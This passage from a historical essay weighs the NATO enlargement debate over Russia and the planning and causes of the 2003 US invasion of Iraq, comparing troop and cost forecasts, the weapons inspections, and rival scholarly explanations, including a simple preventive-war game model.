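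Russia could not prevent the 1999 Kosovo war, but it had some influence on how the war ended. A Russian envoy helped persuade Milosevic to accept terms, and Russia then voted for Security Council Resolution 1244, which endorsed the settlement and NATO's presence in Kosovo. The outcome fits the "uni-multipolar" world that Samuel Huntington described that year.

### Provocation or protection

Critics of NATO enlargement hold that it helped cause the later wars between Russia and its neighbors. The realist scholar John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that Russia's aggression in Ukraine went back to the Clinton administration's decision to enlarge the alliance. According to Chatham House, which rejects this argument, he and opponents of enlargement in the 1990s thought nobody needed to contain Russia because it was "a declining great power" with an aging population and a narrow economy. The critics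 reason, as Waltz and Layne did when they expected balancing, that Russian leaders had cause to resist a stronger alliance whatever its members intended.

A contributor to an exchange published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) argues that Washington should have limited its points of friction with Russia. This would have disappointed eastern European states whose wish to join NATO was, he grants, "understandable and justified", and might have left them somewhat more exposed to Russian influence. But he argues that Russian aggression would have been less likely, and that the United States would not now have to defend countries all across Europe while Russia and China draw closer together.

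Defenders of NATO enlargement answer that Russia would have threatened its neighbors anyway. Alexander Vershbow, an American diplomat who worked on the policy, argues in *Present at the Transformation* (2019) that other factors did more than enlargement to ruin relations with Russia before its 2014 invasion of Ukraine. Russian conduct in the 1990s gives the defenders some support. Moscow kept troops in Georgia and Moldova against the wishes of both governments, when neither country was close to joining NATO.

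The timing of Russian complaints doesn't settle whether NATO enlargement was a pretext found later. Vladimir Putin made his angriest early protest in 2007, eight years after the first new members joined, which could suggest that it was. But War on the Rocks dates the tension to before NATO announced the first round in 1997, so the objection itself was not invented later. *The History of Russian Diplomatic Opposition* proposes that steps toward the Baltic states, Ukraine and Georgia threatened Russia far more than the admission of central European countries did. If so, the case against enlargement is weakest for the decision of 1999 and stronger for later ones.

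Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, but it has not invaded any NATO member. Critics of enlargement can say that Russia attacked the countries it feared would join next, while defenders can say that it attacked those the alliance had left unprotected. Both theories predict the same invasions, so the pattern of attacks does not settle the argument either. The answer depends on what Russia would have done if NATO had not grown. The Carnegie contributor raises this problem when he asks his correspondent what Russia would have had to do differently for enlargement to count as a major cause and not just an excuse.

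The Kosovo war gives some support to critics of NATO enlargement. NATO began it less than two weeks after admitting new members, against a state that had attacked no member, and Peters and colleagues describe it as a significant departure from the alliance's focus on defending its members' borders. Russian planners could therefore reasonably doubt the argument by enlargement's defenders that it threatened nobody because NATO exists to protect its members.

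On balance, there is good evidence that NATO enlargement damaged relations with Russia, but much weaker evidence that it caused the invasions. The Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova suggest that Russia's neighbors had reason to want protection before NATO offered it. In 1999 the United States promised to fight for three more countries, which required very little of it as long as Russia was weak.

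## What Washington expected from invading Iraq, 2001 to 2003

On September 11, 2001, the terrorist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, was living in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country. The Taliban refused to hand him over, and in October the United States attacked. It sent few soldiers. Small teams of CIA officers and special forces guided air strikes, while Afghan militias did most of the ground fighting. The Taliban lost Kabul, the capital, in mid-November and Kandahar, their last stronghold, in early December.

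The speed of the victory in Afghanistan impressed even skeptics of American power. Paul Kennedy, whose book had popularized the idea of American decline, wrote that "nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power". The war also seemed to show that the United States could bring down a government thousands of miles away with very few troops.

On November 21, 2001, President George W. Bush asked his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, about plans for a war with Iraq, according to the chronology in *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007). The Taliban still held Kandahar that day. The administration therefore began planning its second regime change before it could know whether the first would produce a lasting government.

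### The case for acting before threats form

Bush signed *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* on September 17, 2002. In it the White House argued that deterrence, which had worked against a cautious Soviet Union, was less likely to work against "rogue states" whose leaders took more risks. Such states might use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to blackmail the United States and stop it from protecting their neighbors. They might also pass the weapons to terrorists, who had no territory to retaliate against and were willing to die.

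International law had long allowed a state to strike first against an imminent attack, and lawyers usually looked for a visible sign such as a mobilizing army. The White House argued that terrorists and rogue states could hide their weapons and use them without warning. It proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Officials called this preemption, but the policy also covered preventive war because it did not require an attack to be imminent in the usual sense.

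The reasoning can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Suppose a hostile state, if left alone, will do damage *L* with probability *p*, and that a war costing *C* would remove the danger. War is then the better choice if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The White House focused on how much harm a disaster would do, and argued that a greater threat made inaction riskier. It did not discuss the expected cost of a war. Yet if that cost is estimated at a tenth as much, the probability of disaster needed to justify the war is also a tenth as high. The forecasts of troops, money and time were therefore part of the case for invading Iraq, and forecasts that were too low could make an unwise war look prudent.

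The White House set some limits on preemption. It wrote that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat, and that other nations should not use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". It also promised better intelligence and close coordination with allies.

The strategy also called for defenses "beyond challenge" and forces strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from building up their militaries in the hope of "surpassing, or equaling" the United States. George W. Bush published it over his own signature ten years after his father had disowned a leaked 1992 draft with much the same aim. The new version referred to potential adversaries and left out the old draft's lines about allied industrial countries. It was more ambitious about spreading freedom. The planners of 1992 had said that America would not right every wrong, but the White House now promised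 to extend "the benefits of freedom across the globe".

### Krauthammer's larger claim and its conditions

Charles Krauthammer, who had named the unipolar moment in 1990, wrote in the winter of 2002 that the moment had become an era. He noted that the United States spent more on its military than the next twenty countries combined, and that the other major powers had moved closer to it after September 11 rather than forming a coalition against it, as would have been expected from history. He now found his 1990 forecast of three or four decades of preeminence "rather modest".

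Charles Krauthammer defended what he called the new unilateralism. He argued that the United States had stopped after liberating Kuwait in 1991 because the coalition had defined the mission. He preferred Rumsfeld's rule that "the mission determines the coalition". He thought Washington should welcome the Security Council's support for an attack on Iraq but should not let a refusal stop it.

Krauthammer qualified his case by saying that the United States had no need to act as a superpower in East Timor or Bosnia. He thought it should make concessions on lesser matters, avoid needless high-handedness and work with others where possible. He also thought unipolarity would last only if Americans wanted it to.

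Charles Krauthammer had broader aims for American power by the time he gave the lecture *Democratic Realism* (2004) at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In 2002 he had praised America for having no grand vision of a new world and always looking for an exit. He now argued that defeating enemies has its limits and that "at some point, you have to implant something", by which he meant democracy. He proposed spending "blood and treasure" only where it was strategically necessary, so that America would not be committed to intervening everywhere.

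This condition was looser than it sounds, because Krauthammer thought the whole area from North Africa to Afghanistan met it. It also concerned how much a country mattered, not whether outsiders could make it democratic. Krauthammer admitted that the project "may be a bridge too far" and might fail, but said the United States had to try. That answer is persuasive only if trying and failing would leave the United States little worse off than not trying, and he did not estimate how much harm failure would do.

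### A smaller and faster invasion

The Pentagon already had a plan for war with Iraq, last updated in 1998, that called for more than 380,000 troops. Rumsfeld thought this too large and too slow. He wanted a force that could attack at short notice, and like the believers in a revolution in military affairs, he expected speed, surprise and precision weapons to make up for much of the reduction in troops. Before the war, the reporter Jonathan Landay wrote that some of Rumsfeld's civilian aides wanted to go further and rely heavily on air power and Iraqi opposition groups. General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, replied that Iraq was not Afghanistan.

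Franks gave Bush a figure of 275,000 troops in December 2001. By April 2002 he proposed to start the war with 180,000 and build up to 250,000. In May he presented "Running Start", in which air strikes would begin while troops were still arriving and the ground war could open with as little as a Marine unit and two Army brigades. The officers who would have to carry it out worried that more Americans would die. In December 2002 Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the commander of the ground forces, persuaded Rumsfeld to accept a larger invading force. Battle and Blanton judge that the final plan was closer to the early version of 2002 than to the ones that followed.

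Rumsfeld was right that a smaller force could defeat the Iraqi army. In April 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney boasted that the United States had done so with "less than half of the ground forces" used in 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 2003). But the larger force in the old plan would also have given the United States more soldiers to hold the country afterwards.

### Troops after the victory

Officials made very different forecasts of how many troops Iraq would need after Saddam Hussein's fall. The table lists the main forecasts, the basis for each, and their size relative to Iraq's population of about 25 million. The NATO missions in Bosnia and Kosovo began with about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, which would have meant 500,000 in Iraq.

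| When | Forecast | Troops per 1,000 Iraqis | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Franks: up to 250,000 at the end of major combat | 10 | Soldiers would help create a new Iraqi army and police force |
| August 2002 | Franks's planners: 5,000 left by December 2006 | 0.2 | A credible Iraqi government in place before the invasion, and Iraqi units that stayed in barracks |
| February 2003 | General Eric Shinseki: several hundred thousand | 12, if this means 300,000 | Iraq's size and ethnic tensions |
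| February 2003 | Pentagon officials: about 100,000 Americans, plus allies | 4, without allies | A friendly population, little ethnic strife and foreign help |
| Early 2003 | Senior officials: 30,000 to 40,000 by the fall | 1.2 to 1.6 | A decisive end to the war, with Iraqi police and ministries still working |

At a Senate committee hearing on February 25, 2003, Senator Carl Levin asked Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff and a former commander of the peacekeepers in Bosnia, how many troops the operation would require. Shinseki answered that it would probably take roughly the number already mobilized, "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". He added that ethnic tensions in Iraq "could lead to other problems" (Giggenheim, 2003, *Occupying force in Iraq could be in hundreds of thousands*).

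Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, now deputy secretary of defense, told a House committee that such figures were "wildly off the mark". As Schmitt (2003) reported in *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size*, Wolfowitz said Iraq had no history of ethnic strife like Bosnia's or Kosovo's, Iraqis would welcome a force that left as soon as possible, and even France would probably help rebuild the country. He also found it hard to conceive that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war.

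He had reason to know better on two of these points. During the Iraqi revolts of 1991, the administration he served had feared that the country would break up, and in Bosnia NATO had fought only from the air but then needed a large ground force to keep the peace. The belief that Iraqis would welcome the Americans came largely from Iraqi exiles, who promised "sweets and flowers". Cheney repeated it on television on March 16, saying that Americans would "be greeted as liberators".

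Shinseki's figure has weaknesses too. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) points out that Levin wanted to draw attention to the war's costs, and that critics later treated an offhand answer as the right size for the force. Shinseki was not in charge of the plan, and said that Franks would settle the number. But the estimate Wolfowitz dismissed was close to the one that Franks, the war's commander, had given Bush six months earlier. In August 2002, Franks had told Bush to expect as many as 250,000 troops in Iraq at the end of major combat.

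No one in the government had worked out how many troops an occupation would need. RAND's *After Saddam*, a study of the planning and the occupation written for the Army, finds that neither Franks's command nor Rumsfeld's office systematically assessed the number, and that the origin of the 250,000 figure is unclear. McKiernan's staff did compare the tasks with the troops available, but they counted only the units they already had and assumed that Iraqi police would be on duty.

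The forecast of 5,000 troops became the best known after its release in 2007, when about 140,000 Americans were in Iraq. Salon (2007) noted that later administration decisions undercut several of the forecast's assumptions, including that the State Department would set up a provisional government before the invasion. The planners were still wrong to count on a friendly government and a cooperative Iraqi army.

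The length of the occupation was just as uncertain. Franks wrote in his memoirs that he had told Bush in December 2001 to expect "years, not months", but his command's slides from May 2002 put it at months. The slides are better evidence of what planners assumed, because Franks published his memoirs in 2004, when it was already clear that the occupation would be long.

Franks and Rumsfeld acted on the optimistic forecasts as soon as Baghdad fell. Under the plan, troops were to keep arriving until the United States had met its political objectives, but they stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements. On April 16 Franks ordered a withdrawal that would have cut the American force from 175,000 to 30,000 by the start of August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rumsfeld Plan Would Deemphasize Reserves*, the Army had expected to have no more than 50,000 soldiers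 in Iraq in July but had 148,000.

### What the war would cost

Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, said in September 2002 that the war might cost between 1 and 2 percent of national output, or $100 billion to $200 billion. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, called this too high. Lindsey lost his job in December, and late that month Daniels put the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion, about what the 1991 war had cost. That war was a poor guide to the cost of this one, because it had ended without an occupation and allies had paid most of the bill.

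By late February 2003 newspapers were reporting internal Pentagon cost estimates of $60 billion to $95 billion for that fiscal year alone. Wolfowitz told the House committee that the upper figure was too high and that the possible scenarios ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. He would not be more precise, and Rumsfeld said publishing even a range was "not useful". Wolfowitz was right that nobody could predict the cost accurately, but he used that uncertainty only to dismiss the high estimates, when it was equally a reason to prepare for high costs.

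He also expected others to pay much of the cost, since Iraq exported $15 billion to $20 billion in oil a year. That was $600 to $800 per Iraqi, and it would have had to cover the country's imports and public services as well as its reconstruction.

The cost depended mainly on how many soldiers stayed and for how long. *Iraq: The Day After*, a report by an expert task force, put it at about $20 billion a year for several years, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *Introduction to the Executive Summary of Iraq*. Of this, $16.8 billion would support 75,000 peacekeeping troops, or about $224,000 per soldier. At that rate, 300,000 soldiers would cost $67 billion a year, and two years of occupation would exceed the top of Wolfowitz's range, even without the cost of the invasion. Shinseki's troop estimate was therefore incompatible with Daniels's cost estimate.

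### Weapons, inspectors and the Security Council

The main public reason given for war was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In a joint estimate in October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program. A main piece of evidence for that program was Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes, but Energy Department specialists doubted that the tubes were meant for enriching uranium.

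American intelligence agencies had little recent information about Iraq's weapons because United Nations inspectors had left the country in 1998. They reasoned largely from what Iraq had possessed in 1991, what it could not account for, and its long record of deceiving inspectors. This made suspicion reasonable, but records would also be missing if Iraq had destroyed weapons without documenting it. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that this was largely what had happened.

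Colin Powell, now secretary of state, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, persuaded Bush to take the matter to the United Nations. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of serious consequences. Inspectors returned that month. In January their chief, Hans Blix, complained that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament. By March 7 he reported more active cooperation, including the destruction of banned missiles, and said the remaining work would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no sign of a revived nuclear program and said documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

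The inspectors were in effect estimating *p*, the probability of disaster in the earlier comparison, and their findings were lowering the estimate. A few more months of inspections would have cost little compared with a war. Supporters of the invasion could reply that Iraq was cooperating only because an army stood on its border, and that the army could not wait there forever. That is a fair argument against delay, but it does not explain why the administration remained confident in its intelligence after the inspectors' reports.

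The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second Security Council resolution to clear the way for war. France threatened a veto, and the sponsors could not find the nine votes they needed in any case. They withdrew the draft on March 17 and argued that Resolution 1441 and earlier resolutions on Iraq already gave them authority. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, and the invasion began on March 20. NATO had acted in Kosovo without the Council's approval, but the alliance had been united then, whereas France and Germany openly opposed the war in Iraq.

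The invasion plan was poorly suited to the official reason for war. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, quoted by Battle and Blanton, observe that the force was too small to secure Iraq's borders or the hundreds of suspected weapons sites. If the weapons had existed, looters or terrorists could have taken them, which was the danger the White House had cited as its reason for acting early.

### The warnings

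Some of the warnings came from scholars who, like the administration, focused on power. In September 2002, 33 specialists in international relations, many of them realists, paid for an advertisement in the *New York Times* arguing that war with Iraq was not in the national interest. The group, which included Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, argued that the United States could deter Saddam, that no good evidence linked him to al-Qaeda's attacks, and that even an easy victory would leave American troops policing a divided country for years with no clear way out. Scholars have since argued over why the administration went ahead with the invasion.

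Others warned from inside the government. In 1999 Franks's predecessor, General Anthony Zinni, had held a war game called Desert Crossing, in which the players had 400,000 troops and still ended up with disorder. On August 5, 2002, Franks raised the possibility of "catastrophic success", meaning that the regime might collapse so quickly that nobody would be ready for what followed. That evening Powell told Bush that invading would make him "the proud owner of 25 million people".

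The State Department's Future of Iraq project brought together Iraqi exiles and American officials to study what the country would need after Saddam. RAND doubts that it amounted to a workable plan but credits it with asking many of the right questions. The Defense Department, which controlled most of the planning, largely ignored the project and kept its leader, Tom Warrick, from joining the office preparing to run postwar Iraq.

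In February 2003, researchers at the Army War College published a study warning that the United States could win the war and lose the peace. They listed more than a hundred tasks for an occupation, many of which soldiers would have to perform at first, and advised against dissolving the Iraqi army. In *After Saddam Hussein*, published the same month, Jennings (2003) urged Washington to prepare for an occupation of up to two years and to fill the gaps left by removing Iraqi officials.

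A few accurate warnings do not by themselves prove negligence, because a government cannot prepare fully for everything its critics and advisers predict. Officials also feared large numbers of refugees and shortages of food, water and medicine. They planned in detail for that emergency, but it never came.

People with different jobs and politics had independently described the same danger, and the government had no alternative plan in case its assumptions failed. In February 2003, McKiernan's own planners also concluded that the campaign would break all the regime's means of controlling the country, and that the greatest danger to American aims would come just after the regime collapsed, from terrorists, criminals and former officials. McKiernan did not have enough troops to guard against this and fight the Iraqi army at the same time. He chose to accept the risk after the victory, when he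 expected it to matter less.

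## Whether primacy caused the Iraq war

By 2003, the United States had faced no rival of comparable strength since 1991, and Saddam Hussein had defied it for just as long. American forces stopped short of Baghdad in 1991. In December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors, Bill Clinton ordered four days of bombing. George W. Bush ordered an invasion in 2003. A good explanation of the war has to show why the invasion came in 2003 rather than earlier, and why Bush chose Iraq over other hostile states.

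In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) sorts the scholarship into two schools. Scholars in the security school believe that Bush invaded mainly to protect Americans from weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Those in the hegemony school believe that he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, and that the weapons were largely a pretext. The security school has trouble explaining why he chose Iraq, since North Korea's weapons program was more advanced and Iran sponsored terrorism more actively. But if the pursuit of dominance was constant, as the hegemony school suggests, it is hard to see why the United States did not invade in 1998.

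### Confidence as a product of power

In Engelsberg Ideas' *Unipolar America*, Patrick Porter, a professor of international security at the University of Birmingham, argues that American confidence grew out of American power. In his account, when a state becomes far stronger than the rest, its leaders find in its past whatever makes their dominance look natural and deserved. Many writers trace this confidence to American sources, such as a missionary tradition or the belief that the country is exceptional, but Porter expects most states that acquired such power to develop similar ideas, whatever their culture.

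In the American case, he points to people who changed their minds. Dick Cheney and the historian Eliot Cohen had both defended the decision to stop in 1991 as prudent. By 2003, after a decade of economic growth and low-cost military operations, both supported going to Baghdad. Richard Holbrooke, a Democratic diplomat, also became more willing to use force after Bosnia.

Porter compares the United States with two earlier unipoles. The Achaemenid Persians rose in two generations from an obscure mountain people to rulers of an empire that stretched from India to the Aegean. King Darius claimed that a god had given him the whole world, so the Persians saw a revolt by Greek cities on the Aegean coast as an offense against heaven. The revolt helped prompt Darius's son Xerxes to invade Greece in 480 BC. When a storm wrecked his bridges across the Hellespont, the strait between Asia and Europe, Xerxes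 had the water whipped three hundred times. The Greeks later defeated his fleet at Salamis.

China's Ming dynasty (1368 to 1644) was dominant for much longer. Its court expected peoples it considered lesser to submit, and Nurhaci, the ruler of the Manchus on the northeastern frontier, took advantage of this by making a show of submission for three decades while he built up his state. When Japan invaded Korea, he offered the Ming his troops, and the court rewarded him with the title of dragon-tiger general. The Manchus later conquered China.

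The comparisons support Porter's claim that very different cultures can produce a similar self-regard. But the Persian court erred by launching a distant invasion, and the Ming court by leaving a growing rival alone. So even if great power does make leaders overconfident, we can't predict from that whether they will attack. Porter also picked cases that fit his argument, and leaders can be overconfident without primacy, as Saddam was when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. His account is most useful for explaining why so many officials in both parties expected the invasion of Iraq to be easy.

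### A war to demonstrate strength

In *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, Butt (2019) gives dominance a more direct role, calling the invasion a "performative war". He argues that the strongest state depends on others not daring to challenge it, a condition he calls generalized deterrence. In his account, nineteen men with box cutters damaged the belief that nobody could touch the United States on September 11, and American leaders wanted to restore it by winning a fight that the rest of the world would watch. Beating the Taliban was not enough, because they were too weak and the war was plainly retaliation. Saddam was a suitable target because he had defied the United States for a decade but was isolated and militarily weak, and Americans already detested him.

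If Butt is right, Saddam could not have avoided war by making concessions, because none would have shown American strength as a victory would. Butt compares the administration with Sir Henry Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in southern Africa. In 1878 Frere wanted a war with the Zulus so that others in the region would learn that resisting Britain was futile.

Butt's best evidence is what Pentagon officials told one another. On the evening of September 11, 2001, Donald Rumsfeld said the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan "to prove that we're, you know, big and strong". A week later Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, warned Rumsfeld that a limited attack might look like "a sign of weakness rather than strength". On September 30 Rumsfeld proposed to Bush that the United States aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and "another key State (or two)". In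 a strategy paper of November 27, military planners listed ways a war with Iraq might start, including a dispute over inspections.

Butt also disputes the view that weapons were the motive. In early 2002 American intelligence agencies did not rank Iraq among their five most pressing concerns. The administration never asked them for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, and they wrote one only because members of Congress demanded it. Between November 2002 and March 2003 UN inspectors made more than 700 visits without finding an active weapons program. He argues that a government that really feared hidden weapons would have welcomed the inspections and become less afraid as they continued.

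He also doubts the popular explanations that the war was fought for oil, since Chinese and Russian companies later won production contracts in Iraq, or for democracy, since prewar documents mention a stable Iraq more often than a democratic one.

The memos show that senior officials wanted to make an example of somebody, but not that this motive was an alternative to security. In the September 30 memo, Rumsfeld wrote that a key aim of the war was to make other states stop supporting terrorism. Aaron Friedberg, who worked for Cheney, said the point of the "demonstration effect" was "to reestablish deterrence". These officials saw frightening hostile governments as a way to protect Americans, so the documents fit both schools. Most of the documents also come from Rumsfeld's circle, while the decision was Bush's. In March 2002 Bush told three senators that "we're taking him out", which is good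 evidence of what he wanted but not of his reasons.

The political scientist David Lake doubts that the administration would have valued a demonstration at more than the $50 billion it expected the war to cost. Butt replies that Lake never shows why it wouldn't have. Butt's argument is stronger. The demonstration looked worthwhile partly because $50 billion was only about half a percent of a year's American output, a low price if officials believed that one victory would intimidate several governments.

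### Fear, power and hubris

The historian Melvyn Leffler interviewed many of Bush's officials for his book *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) and checked their recollections against the documents he could obtain. He weighs fear, power and hubris together. Bush and his advisers feared another attack and felt responsible for failing to stop the first. They were confident that American forces could easily destroy a threat like Iraq, and a review in War on the Rocks notes that the quick defeat of the Taliban made them more so. Their hubris was to believe that they could also quickly install a representative government. Bush wanted a more democratic Iraq, but Leffler insists that this goal did not motivate him to act.

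Leffler argues that the war was not inevitable, a point the CIA (2023) stresses in its review of his book. He believes that Bush remained undecided until January 2003, when Iraq had failed to comply fully with the new inspections. He cites Bush's agreement with Tony Blair in the summer of 2002 that war would be unnecessary if Saddam disclosed his weapons and gave them up. Butt thinks Bush had decided by November 2001. Both scholars cite a letter Blair wrote to Bush on October 11, 2001. "I have no doubt we need to deal with Saddam," Blair wrote, adding that they could devise a strategy for a later date. Leffler reads this as a rough timetable for putting pressure on Iraq, while Butt reads it as an agreement to overthrow the regime. Stieb expects such disagreements to continue even after new documents are released, because scholars will interpret them through different frameworks.

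Costigliola, Casler and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-6*, praise Leffler's research but question how much he trusts his witnesses. Richard Immerman, a historian of intelligence, finds the book uncomfortably close to "the history that policymakers want to be written". The political scientist James Lebovic asks why officials who so feared Iraq's weapons worried so little that Iraqi troops would use them against the invaders. His colleague Megan Stewart points out that Bush refused the inspectors more time just when they seemed to be making progress. Leffler replies that self-defense also appears as the motive in documents written at the time. He adds that the officials are unlikely to welcome his portrayal of them as having too much fear, power and hubris, and too little prudence.

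Leffler argues persuasively that the fear was sincere. But officials who sincerely fear a weapon may still prefer removing its owner to any arrangement that would leave him in place, and Colin Powell thought Bush might have this preference. According to Butt, Powell warned Bush in August 2002 that the United Nations might solve the problem, that there would then be no war, and that this might be less "clean" than "taking the guy out". Fear explains why Bush wanted to act against Iraq, but not why he was unwilling to let the inspections continue.

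### When a preventive war can be rational

It can be rational for a government to attack without proof. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) use game theory to work out when a preventive war makes sense against a state that may be arming in secret. If everyone could see a weapons program, and the weaker state knows that arming will bring an attack, it does not arm, and there is peace. A secret program is more dangerous because the weaker state may hope to finish its weapons before anyone notices, and the stronger state, knowing this, may attack on suspicion.

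A simplified version of their game uses the comparison behind the Bush administration's case for acting early, with *L* as the loss if the opponent acquired the weapons and *C* as the cost of a war. If *q* is the probability that the opponent is secretly arming, war is the better choice when

*q* > *C* / *L*.

In the game, though, *q* depends on what the weaker state expects. If the stronger state never attacked without proof, the weaker state would gain by arming. If the stronger state always attacked, the weaker state would waste money by arming, so it would not arm, and the stronger state would have no reason to attack. Neither side can therefore follow a predictable policy.

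Suppose the weapons would cost the stronger state 50 and a war would cost it 5. The opponent would gain 50 from having the weapons, the program would cost it 10, and nobody can detect the program. The game then has a single balance point:

- The opponent arms 10 percent of the time, because 5/50 is the probability at which attacking and waiting are equally costly for the stronger state.
- The stronger state attacks 80 percent of the time. That leaves a 20 percent chance that an armed opponent escapes attack and gains 50, which is worth 10 and just pays for the program.

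The stronger state usually goes to war, and in nine of every ten wars it finds no weapons program. If losses from war were 25 instead of 5, the opponent would arm half the time, and only half the wars would be mistaken. If losses were more than 50, the stronger state would tolerate the weapons. Mistaken wars are therefore more common when losses from war are low, which is one of Debs and Monteiro's main conclusions. In their view, the absence of weapons in Iraq does not prove that the decision to invade was irrational.

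This is the most exact account of how primacy could contribute to a war. Primacy lowers *C*, so less suspicion is needed to justify an attack. The account also helps explain why the United States attacked Iraq rather than North Korea. North Korea had a more advanced program, but its artillery could hit Seoul, so a war there would have been far more destructive.

Inspections change the result. Suppose inspectors would catch a secret program with probability *s*, and that being attacked costs the opponent 50. If the stronger state attacks only on proof, the opponent can expect the following from arming:

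50 × (1 − *s*) − 50 × *s* − 10 = 40 − 100 × *s*.

This is zero or less once *s* reaches 0.4, so inspectors who would catch two in five secret programs would make both arming and war pointless. Inspectors also close off the cheapest places to build weapons, which makes a program more expensive, as a contributor to the academic blog The Duck of Minerva explains. These numbers do not include that effect.

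The winter of 2002 to 2003 is therefore hard to fit to the model, because inspectors were working in Iraq with wide access. A defender of Debs and Monteiro can answer that Bush's officials thought inspectors would miss a well-hidden program, so they believed *s* was low. Given Iraq's long record of deception, that view was reasonable in November 2002 but much harder to defend by March 2003.

A contributor to Washington Monthly also objects that if the United States could invade and occupy all of Iraq, it could have bombed a few nuclear facilities instead. But it probably could not have bombed a program whose location was secret. His other objection, that the model does not explain the occupation, seems right.

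### What each side got wrong

Debs and Monteiro were partly answering Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). Bargaining theorists argue that because war destroys lives and money, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome the war would produce. They usually explain a failure to agree by saying either that the sides are hiding information from each other or that one of them can't make a believable promise about the future.

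Lake argues that the underlying dispute was over which country would dominate the Persian Gulf, and that Saddam could not credibly promise never to rearm. Both points fit bargaining theory, but Lake does not think hidden information mattered much. Each government had formed "self-deluding beliefs and expectations", and would have known better if it had used the evidence available to it. He adds that bargaining theorists leave out the cost of governing a country after defeating it. He concludes that the study of war needs a theory of how people actually behave.

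Debs and Monteiro reply that they can explain the invasion "strictly within a rationalist framework". The prewar forecasts support Lake's account, at least on the costs of the war. Officials dismissed the higher estimates of troops and money without working out better ones. In the numerical example, a leader who believes that war costs 5 will attack if there is a 10 percent chance that the weapons exist. If the true cost is 60, attacking would be a mistake even if the weapons certainly existed. The leader has reasoned correctly from a bad estimate of *C*, and Debs and Monteiro's model does not explain where that estimate came from.

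Saddam's errors were as large. Iraq officially denied having banned weapons and gave inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002, but its position remained ambiguous because it did not prove that the weapons were gone. Iraqi records captured after the invasion, and interviews with Saddam and his former officials, suggest several reasons for this.

One reason Saddam Hussein did not give inspectors a full account of his weapons was Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his keeping inspectors out. He was so secretive that some of his commanders were stunned when he told them, about three months before the invasion, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. An honest account would also have exposed earlier lies,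 and it would still have had gaps because Iraq had poor records of the weapons it had secretly destroyed. The inspectors also wanted access to the palaces and security services that protected Saddam from coups.

Above all, Saddam did not expect an American army to reach Baghdad. He thought that France and Russia would restrain Washington, and that the Americans would not accept the casualties of taking the city. He had some grounds for this because, as the Duck of Minerva contributor notes, Iraq had repeatedly broken the terms that ended the Gulf War, and the United States had responded only with occasional air strikes. He relied on that record and did not allow for how much September 11 had changed the risks Americans would accept. Much of this evidence comes from prisoners, who had as much reason to give self-serving accounts as Leffler's witnesses did.

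Saddam gave way late, letting inspectors into presidential compounds from January 2003. Between December 2002 and March 2003, intermediaries passed on offers that included letting several thousand American troops or FBI agents search the country. According to Butt, the administration rejected them, which he takes as proof that no concession would have been enough. Another reading, based on Lake's argument, is that officials had stopped believing anything Saddam promised. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a government that wants war and one that completely distrusts its opponent would both reject the same offer.

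### Why Iraq, why 2003 and why not earlier

The table compares the four accounts that offer a cause, using the same questions for each. Some of the answers for 1991 and 1998 are inferences from their arguments.

| | Why Iraq | Why 2003 | Why not 1991 | Why not 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | Officials thought it would fall easily | American power and confidence were at their peak | Unipolarity was new and leaders were still cautious | No clear answer, since confidence was already high |
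| Butt | It was defiant, weak and friendless | September 11 had damaged American standing | The Gulf War had just displayed American strength | Nobody had humiliated the United States on that scale |
| Leffler | Officials thought it combined weapons, hostility and links to terrorists | September 11 made old risks intolerable | Officials expected a coup and thought Iraq was crippled | Containment still seemed tolerable |
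| Debs and Monteiro | It might be arming, and a war looked cheap | September 11 raised the feared loss, after four years without inspectors | Inspectors were about to enter Iraq and destroy its weapons | The feared loss did not yet justify an invasion |

Three of the four accounts rely on September 11 to explain why the war happened when it did, and according to Stieb few analysts dispute that the invasion would have been almost inconceivable without the attacks. The misjudgments Lake describes can't explain the timing, since both governments had misread each other for years. All four accounts also depend on Iraq's weakness. Fear of weapons and terrorism might have made North Korea or Iran the target, but Iraq was the hostile state that officials thought they could defeat most easily.

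Stieb adds that the Gulf War's messy ending had left many American politicians wanting to remove Saddam Hussein. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made regime change in Iraq official American policy, but it passed no such act for Iran or North Korea.

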